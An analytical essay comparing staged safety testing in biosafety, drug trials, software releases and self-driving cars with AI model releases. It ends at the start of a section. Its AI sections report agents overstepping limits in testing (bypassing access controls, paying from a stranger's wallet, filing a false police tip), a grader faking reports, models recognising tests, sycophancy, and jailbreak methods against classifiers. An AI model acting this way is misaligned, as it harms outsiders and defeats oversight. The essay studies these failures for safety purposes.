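Most of what biologists know about laboratory accidents comes from published reports. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals, accident databases and online reports. They found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past a containment barrier. In 12 of the escapes, the pathogen got past the secondary barriers and into the outside world.

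Mistakes in procedure, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or sniffing a culture plate, caused 69% of the infections. Organisms in risk group 2, such as *Salmonella*, accounted for 81% of infections, and those in group 4, such as Ebola virus, for 1%. This difference is weak evidence that strict containment works, because far more people handle *Salmonella* than Ebola virus. Group 2 would probably account for the most infections even if the strictest laboratories were no safer.

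A few large events account for much of the totals. One *Salmonella* outbreak, among students and laboratory employees in 38 American states, made up 109 of the 309 infections. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and let *Brucella* bacteria escape, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis. A long run of small accidents is therefore a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

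Nobody knows how many accidents the surveys miss. Few countries require laboratories to report them, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier survey, which covered only about three fewer years. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched. A 1951 survey sent to about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections, only a third of which had been published. Some cases are never counted because their source is uncertain, as when a technician who falls ill with *Salmonella* may have caught it from food outside work.

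The amount of laboratory work is also unknown. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of BSL-3 laboratories worldwide at several thousand, but describes even that number as uncertain. Without a count of the people or experiments at risk, researchers cannot calculate an accident rate from a list of accidents.

The best figures come from laboratories that must report by law. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people approved to handle listed organisms and toxins, and it received 273 reports of releases, about three for every 100 people. The program counts exposing a worker as a release, as well as letting an organism past the primary barriers. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. From 2004 to 2010, the same kind of laboratory sent in 639 reports, 11 of which involved infections. No one died, and none of the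 infections spread to other people.

Reports have tripled, from about 91 a year to 273, although fewer people now have access. Laboratories are probably reporting more of their minor accidents rather than having more accidents, because at the earlier rate of infection the 273 releases would have made about five people ill. A barrier can therefore fail hundreds of times a year without causing disease, which is what layered containment is supposed to achieve, though vaccines, prompt treatment and luck may also have helped. These laboratories are among the most closely inspected in the country, so their rate can't be applied to a college class growing *Salmonella*.

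### The SARS cases of 2003 and 2004

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003. Health authorities had stopped it from passing between people by July, but in the following months the virus infected staff at three research institutes. Because so little SARS remained elsewhere, investigators could trace these cases to laboratories with a confidence that is rare for common infections.

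| Place | Date | Laboratory | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | BSL-3 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | BSL-4 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | BSL-3 | 747 | 11 |

The case numbers come from Blacksell and colleagues, and the biosafety levels come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three events to procedural errors. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus did not know that SARS virus had contaminated the culture. In Taiwan, a scientist hurried to clean up a spill inside a cabinet without proper protection. In Beijing, staff moved virus from the high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one and worked with it there, believing they had killed it.

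All three laboratories had the barriers that the rules recommended. In Beijing and Taiwan, people bypassed them. In Singapore, the student took precautions for the wrong virus. A stricter laboratory would have done little to prevent any of these errors, but a test to confirm that the virus was dead would have prevented the largest outbreak.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts four infections from the Beijing laboratory, which suggests that the other seven people caught the virus outside it. Blacksell and colleagues list only two laboratory infections from mainland China, so the counts disagree even for one of the most closely studied episodes in the field. Across the three events, health workers had to find and monitor 905 people who had been near a patient, and this final barrier, outside the laboratory, contained the virus.

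High containment failed three times in nine months with the SARS virus. The failure rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody recorded how many laboratories were working with the virus or for how many hours.

### Whether biosafety levels work

None of these surveys separates the effect of the biosafety levels from the effects of training, vaccines and treatment. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, comes closest. It uses statistical models of 1,126 incidents to find what distinguished the 148 that led to outbreaks of at least five cases, and the 81 deaths. In these models, laboratories with higher containment had better outcomes. But CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* adds that the biosafety level mattered little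 compared with the cause of the accident. Failing to kill a pathogen fully before handling it, the error in Beijing, multiplied the odds of an outbreak by about 100.

The dataset contains only reported accidents, so the study can offer evidence about what makes an accident worse, but not about whether BSL-3 laboratories have fewer accidents than BSL-2 ones. BSL-3 laboratories usually also have better-trained staff and more inspections, and medicine changed as much as laboratories did over the 125 years. A randomised trial would settle the question, but nobody will run one because the control group would have to handle pathogens such as Ebola virus on an open bench.

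Many individual practices also lack good evidence. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports the gaps found when the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and Chatham House reviewed the research behind these practices. Laboratories normally have their safety cabinets recertified every year, for example, but little evidence supports that interval over any other. Some make staff shower when they leave rooms where they were unlikely to have been contaminated. The review warns against biosafety "folklore", because unnecessary rules tire people and can give them a false sense of security.

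The evidence for particular barriers is fairly good, although nobody has measured the benefit of the four levels as complete packages. An engineer can measure whether a filter stops particles and whether air flows inward. Sometimes records of how people were infected are enough, without a trial, to show that banning a practice would remove a route of infection. In an early study of 50 typhoid infections in laboratories, investigators knew the route in 23 cases, and 16 of those people had sucked bacteria into a glass tube by mouth.

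### How many drugs pass each phase

Drug trials give much better evidence about the stages themselves, because companies and regulators count how many candidates enter and leave each one. After tests on cells and animals, researchers give a drug to a small group of people in phase I to find a tolerable dose. In phase II, they look for signs that it works in patients. In phase III, they usually compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group.

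| Step | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 40–65% |
| Phase II | About 40% |
| Phase III and final approval together | Roughly 40–60% (calculated) |
| All steps from phase I onward | About 10% |

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the first two rates as historical averages, and *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives the overall rate. The third rate is the overall rate divided by the share of drugs that reach phase III. If 65% pass phase I and 40% pass phase II, 26% reach phase III, and the third rate is 10 ÷ 26, or about 38%. If only 40% pass phase I, 16% reach phase III, and the third rate is about 63%. The averages describe different sets of drugs, so the third rate is only a rough estimate.

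The approval rate for a recent cohort of drugs takes years to become clear. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed 261 cancer drugs that entered human trials in the United States between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 27 of them, or 10.3%, but 227 were still in development or had an unknown status.

Roughly half of the drugs that pass two rounds of human testing fail afterwards. Some fail for commercial reasons, but others turn out to be ineffective or unsafe. One cause is that small trials can give wrong results, and companies advance the drugs that appear to work. Suppose 30 of 100 drugs entering phase II really work. The trials correctly pass 24 of these, but by chance also pass 17 of the 70 that don't work. The phase II results are correct for 77 of the 100 drugs, yet 17 of the 41 that go on to phase III, or 41%, don't work.

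Early phases of drug trials also test for different things than later ones, and a better result in one phase may not carry over to the next. Drugs discovered with the help of AI pass phase I nearly 90% of the time, far above the historical average, but pass phase II at the usual rate of about 40%. Researchers dispute the reason. One explanation is that most of these projects target well-understood biology, which makes unexpected safety problems less likely but does not make the drugs more effective.

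The pass rates show that later stages keep finding failures that earlier ones missed, which is a good reason not to skip them. They don't measure how many patients the phases protect, since no country approves half its drugs without trials to provide a comparison. Even phase III misses rare harms, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. By the rule of three, a side effect seen in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect up to about one in 1,000.

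A new drug takes 10 to 15 years and more than $1 billion to develop, and failed candidates account for about three-quarters of the cost. An AI company that replaces its best model every few months can copy the order of clinical trial phases much more easily than their length.

### Software updates for a few users first

Software companies run a similar sequence in hours. In a canary release, a company sends perhaps 1% of its traffic to a new version and the rest to the old one. A monitoring program compares crashes, errors and response times in the two groups. If the new version does worse by more than a set amount, the system automatically returns its users to the old version. Otherwise, the company increases the share in steps until everyone has the new version.

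Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute, of which 0.1% normally fail, and a faulty update raises the failure rate to 2%. If the new version first receives only 1% of the traffic, it handles 1,000 requests a minute and fails on about 20, when the old version would have failed on one. After five minutes, about 100 requests have failed, the difference is obvious, and the system reverses the update. Sending the update to everyone for the same five minutes would have caused about 10,000 failures.

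The old version acts as a control group, which most pilots lack. If errors rise in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the update. The method works best for faults that appear quickly and a program can count. It may miss a fault that builds up over a week. Switching back to the old version also does not restore files the new one deleted.

Google's reliability engineers estimated in 2016 that about 70% of the company's outages followed changes to running systems, so safer updates could prevent many of them. But that figure doesn't measure how many outages gradual release prevents. Companies that adopt gradual release usually improve their testing and monitoring too, so a fall in outages would not show which change caused it. Engineers widely accept the practice, but there are few firm measurements of its effect.

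In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers all at once, after an automated checker that also had a bug approved it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many could not receive the correction until somebody repaired them by hand. Sending the file to 1% of these computers first would probably have limited the damage to a small fraction of that number. One incident can't establish the average benefit of small first releases, but the case for them doesn't depend on knowing it, because they directly limit how many computers receive a faulty file before it is caught.

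### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial produced some of the strongest evidence on any AI system before its general use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. Radiologists still made the decisions, which limited the harm the software could do if it performed badly.

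The results came in stages. According to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), interim analyses had already shown 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. These findings were promising, but screening can find more cancers by picking up slow ones that would never have harmed anybody. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next round of screening. The researchers had to wait about two years after each woman's screening to count them.

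In the final results, published in January 2026, women in the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces these cancers. It was designed to show that AI is not meaningfully worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result met that standard narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was just below the limit.

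Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

The trial is convincing because random assignment made the two groups alike and the researchers fixed the question and the acceptable result beforehand. Its result applies only to one screening programme and one version of the software, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies as Transpara 1.7.0. The trial did not show whether using the software reduces deaths. Enrolment began in April 2021, nearly five years before the full results, and a hospital buying such software now may get a newer version that no trial of this size has tested.

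### Waymo's expansion and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has learned mostly from operating them. It expanded area by area and added freeway service later and in fewer places. Only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway service by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. Injury crashes are common enough that such a large difference over that distance is hard to attribute to chance. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

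The analysis has weaknesses that the Swedish trial avoided. Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers, so the result depends on comparing Waymo with the right human drivers, on similar roads and in similar conditions. Waymo chose the comparison itself and benefits from a favorable result. A poor comparison could easily shift the figure by several points, but the error would have to be very large to account for the whole 82% gap.

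On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, and the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

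The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. If freeway construction zones made up one mile in 10,000, they would account for only 27,000 of those miles, and the cars could handle them badly without noticeably changing the average. A count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car enters a closed lane but hits nobody. The department acted on near-misses, which NIH also wants biosafety laboratories to report.

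More testing before launch might have exposed this fault, since construction zones are common. But a company can't anticipate every unusual situation, and some will appear only on public roads. The gradual expansion limited the consequences. Freeway driving was a separate step, so the state could withdraw it and leave the taxis running on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

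MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the state's order covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its permit for commercial service. The company therefore can't send empty cars back onto the state's freeways to show that it has fixed the problem. It has to gather that evidence under tighter conditions first, as a plant breeder would have to return to the greenhouse after a field trial went wrong.

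## What AI releases so far show about testing in stages

AI releases give more direct evidence about staged testing than medicines or driverless taxis do, though most of it comes from the companies that ran the tests. A company can show that its testers found faults, or that a safeguard resisted attack, without showing how much harm the testing or the safeguard prevented.

### Faults found before release

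Testers find faults before release, and companies fix many of them, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks its automated red team found in GPT-6 Astra. The best-documented example is OpenAI's joint testing with the British and American institutes in 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened to the dozen or more weaknesses the UK testers reported in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

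The testers worked with OpenAI from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

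The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could also have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI found them after release, so the case is an example of quick repair, not of successful testing before release.

A list of repaired flaws does not show how many remain, but two teams can estimate that number by searching independently and comparing their lists. If the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 4 that the first team also found, the second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. Its 10 are therefore probably about a third of the total, or around 30. Together the teams have found 18 and missed about 12. OpenAI's safeguards went through three other testing campaigns lasting more than 5,000 hours, but its account does not give the overlap with the UK institute's findings.

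It is harder to confirm a fix for a fault in a model's behaviour than for a flaw in software. Researchers had found that frontier models would resort to blackmail in invented scenarios. According to its alignment blog, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this in the original tests, but some of that improvement could come from models recognising the scenario. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025, on extreme situations such as framing someone for financial crimes, the model often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore left the full results out of the system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release. In an explanation quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company said it did not trust the results to represent real situations.

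Internal use can reveal behaviour that invented scenarios do not. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data while outside access was limited. In its April 2026 risk report on the model, Anthropic acknowledged the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. The company learned this before it offered a model of that class to the public.

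### How well the classifiers resist attack

The best published measurements of an added safeguard are of the classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

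Attackers found two ways around the early classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately. They could scatter a forbidden request among harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded by judging each answer together with the request that produced it. This made attacks harder but took more computation, so the team added a first check that uses little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

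In the newest version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers measured the overlap in errors and found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do. Layered containment needs this kind of independence between checks.

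Anthropic tested each version by paying people to try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Requests refused in ordinary use | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) |
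|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest version refused one request in 2,000 in a month-long trial on real traffic, and some of those refusals may have been correct. If the earlier version in the table cost about as much to run as the 2025 original, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The fall in cost is the clearest improvement, and it matters because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a cheap safeguard.

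The improvement in security is less certain. At the earlier version's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different models, and the rewards and some of the questions changed between rounds.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Paid testers had found no such jailbreak in the previous version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore measures resistance to its participants, and a determined group might do better.

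A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks that disguised the requests. Since the drop varied so much, attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Safeguards also differ widely between models. In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reports that its attacks succeeded on 26% of biological tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and on 60% with GPT-5.5.

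### Biology scores and work at the bench

Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that a model that scores well on dangerous skills would help a real attacker. Two experiments on this question, published in February 2026, got very different results, largely because one tested people on a screen and the other in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those who also had language models answered over 17%. On one test of practical virology knowledge, language models raised the average score from 0.051 to 0.277.

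*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which is the largest public experiment of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The tasks, which included growing cells and producing a harmless virus, together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

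Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

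Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%.

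The trial shows that high scores on computer-based tests can greatly overstate what a beginner achieves in the lab. It does not show that the ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary, because they have to cover later models as well as those of mid-2025. Anthropic has complained that such studies are out of date by the time they finish. That applies here too, and today's models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they could recognise its errors.

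### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Computer security offers a more direct test because testers can run an attack and see whether it works. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review supports the claim about exploitation but leaves unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws in practice.

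To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

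The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for defenders to search for flaws, and they might have found many of them using older models with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

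Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code, then comparing the confirmed flaws each finds. Epoch AI expects the newer model's advantage to be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, which saves scarce human time.

The tests therefore gave Anthropic good reason to restrict the model's ability to build attacks, but they do not measure how many attacks the restriction prevented. That number depends on how many attackers would have used the model, what other tools they had, and how quickly defenders repaired their software.

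### The flattering update

OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even though the update had gone through several checks. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good and that people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI's leaders weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

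The small trial failed because it measured users' approval. People often enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters more can score better. A larger trial would only have confirmed the misleading result more precisely. OpenAI had probably also caused the flattery by training the model on users' approval. It had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery.

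The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Before the reversal, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted the model to have. OpenAI had already published guidance that its models should not be sycophantic.

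OpenAI could reverse the update within days because it had kept the old version and controlled the servers. The rollout gave OpenAI much less protection because it lasted only a day, and most of the monitoring happened after everybody had the update. Pausing at 1% of users for several days could have limited the harm, but only if someone was checking the model's responses for flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a score. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. These changes were sensible, particularly giving more weight to expert testers, the only people who had noticed anything wrong before launch.

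### Misbehaviour discovered months later

The 2026 incidents were worse in one respect: the tests themselves exposed outsiders to harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaving agents. The first six under its new disclosure framework appeared in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the total had reached 19. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

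In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model found the details of somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it to complete a test. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should continue, so a monitor reading OpenAI's records of that reasoning could have raised an alarm the same day. In the hospital case, OpenAI instead relied on a second model to grade the work, and that grader marked some of the improper answers as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that such errors teach agents to cheat. Graders can also misbehave, as on October 6, when one tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

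Anthropic published its own report on October 9. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when, on July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and that investigators never received it. The police learned of the message when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted.

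Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable" and Anthropic as admitting that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". Haiku 4.5 had been publicly available for about nine months by then. It was far from Anthropic's most capable model, so a threshold based on dangerous abilities would not have singled it out. The danger came from letting it act on live websites unsupervised and with incomplete instructions.

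OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and testing, and Anthropic has done so for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This addresses the delay, although the classifier might not recognize the use of a form on an ordinary website as an escape attempt.

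The table sets these cases beside some that testing caught earlier.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that got Astra to help build exploits | Tests before release | OpenAI's automated red team | Before launch |
| Gaps in OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes and products | UK AI Security Institute | Between May and August 2025, over repeated rounds |
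| A long-running model's attempts to get around restrictions | Internal deployment | OpenAI | During limited use by staff |
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | General release | CAISI | After launch |
| GPT-4o's flattery | General release | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | Within three days of the start of the rollout |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet | Testing | OpenAI | In September, over two months later |
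| False police tip | Testing on live websites | Anthropic | Too late for the police to hear of it before October 7 |

These cases are not a representative sample, because companies can publish only the faults they notice and may choose which to describe. Even so, people who deliberately searched for a kind of fault usually found it early. The long delays occurred where a company assumed a test was safe and did not monitor it like a real deployment.

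### Right once, or right every time

Release tests can also mislead by counting a model's success on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often leading models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture and following a simple rule. There are 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each group.

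The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without tools, and calculated from the results how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

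GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it failed a few questions almost every time and answered the rest reliably. Repeating a question exposes occasional errors, but testers can find a consistent failure only by asking the question that causes it. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures in just one of the four variants. A developer that fixes a fault and rechecks only the original wording could easily miss it in another form.

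Models probably fail at easy tasks less often in general than they did on these questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not ask them to answer each one 16 times. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with building weapons or escaping from a sandbox.

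The method is still useful for release tests. A test for a dangerous skill should check whether the model ever succeeds. A safeguard or a rule against unauthorised purchases has to hold every time, so its test should check whether the model ever fails.

Safeguards also led Claude Opus 5.5 to refuse 1.6% of attempts at these harmless exam questions, which lowered its score on the stricter measure by 4.4 points. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers evidently does not apply to every safeguard on every model.

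### Why nobody has compared staged and unstaged releases

No study has compared AI models released in stages with similar models released all at once. Comparing past releases would not show whether staging works, because companies restrict the models they consider most dangerous. If Mythos Preview contributed to more attacks than an ordinary chatbot, the restriction would not be the cause, just as intensive care does not cause the high death rate among its patients. Careful companies also tend to monitor their models more, so they find and report more faults than companies that release models all at once without monitoring them.

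A fair comparison of staged and immediate release would assign updates to each method at random. A company could use routine updates that pose no severe danger, releasing half to everyone at once and the other half to 1% of users for a week, then more widely only if they met conditions set in advance. Both groups would need equally thorough monitoring. People who did not know how an update had been released would judge which faults were serious, and the researchers would count the users affected.

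Such a trial would need many updates. Suppose 10% of immediate releases cause a serious fault that reaches most users, and staging cuts that to 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 430 updates in each group, or 860 in total. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, and at that pace one company would need more than 170 years. Comparing the number of users affected would require fewer updates, because a fault caught at the 1% stage reaches about a hundredth as many people. But if one update in ten is faulty, even 100 updates would produce only about ten faults to compare.

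Several companies could pool their smaller updates, provided they agreed on what counts as a fault. When the harm can spread between users, they would have to assign whole updates rather than individual users. If half the public received a model good at hacking, they could use it to attack the other half, and the two groups would no longer be separate.

No responsible company would decide at random whether to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic, so researchers will have to learn from incidents and near-misses, which requires better records. Each report would need to give the stage at which the fault arose, the date somebody noticed it, the number of people exposed in the meantime, and the number of runs or conversations in which the fault could have occurred. Anthropic gave a figure of this last kind when it disclosed its models' break-ins in July, after reviewing more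 than 141,000 records from cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. OpenAI's 19 cases lack such a figure, so they can't be turned into a rate, and the surveys of laboratory infections have much the same limitation.

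## Where the comparison with biosafety holds and where it fails

The case for borrowing from biosafety is an argument by analogy. Biologists' safeguards work because certain things are true of laboratories, so they should work for AI if the same things are true of AI companies. The argument has five premises:

1. People can classify the hazard before the dangerous work begins.
2. Barriers reliably hold the thing they contain.
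3. Containment is the normal state, and release is the exception.
4. Someone other than the laboratory sets the standard.
5. A careful laboratory does not lose out to careless rivals.

A premise can turn out false for AI in two ways. The comparison itself may fail because AI differs so much from microbes that the safeguard would not work however well a company applied it, which calls for a different safeguard. Or the safeguard would work but companies have not applied it, which calls for enforcement. After an accident, one can tell which is the case by asking whether the accident would still have happened if the company had followed the biologists' practice exactly.

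### Classifying a hazard that does not exist yet

An AI developer has nothing to classify when work begins, because a model's abilities appear only during training.

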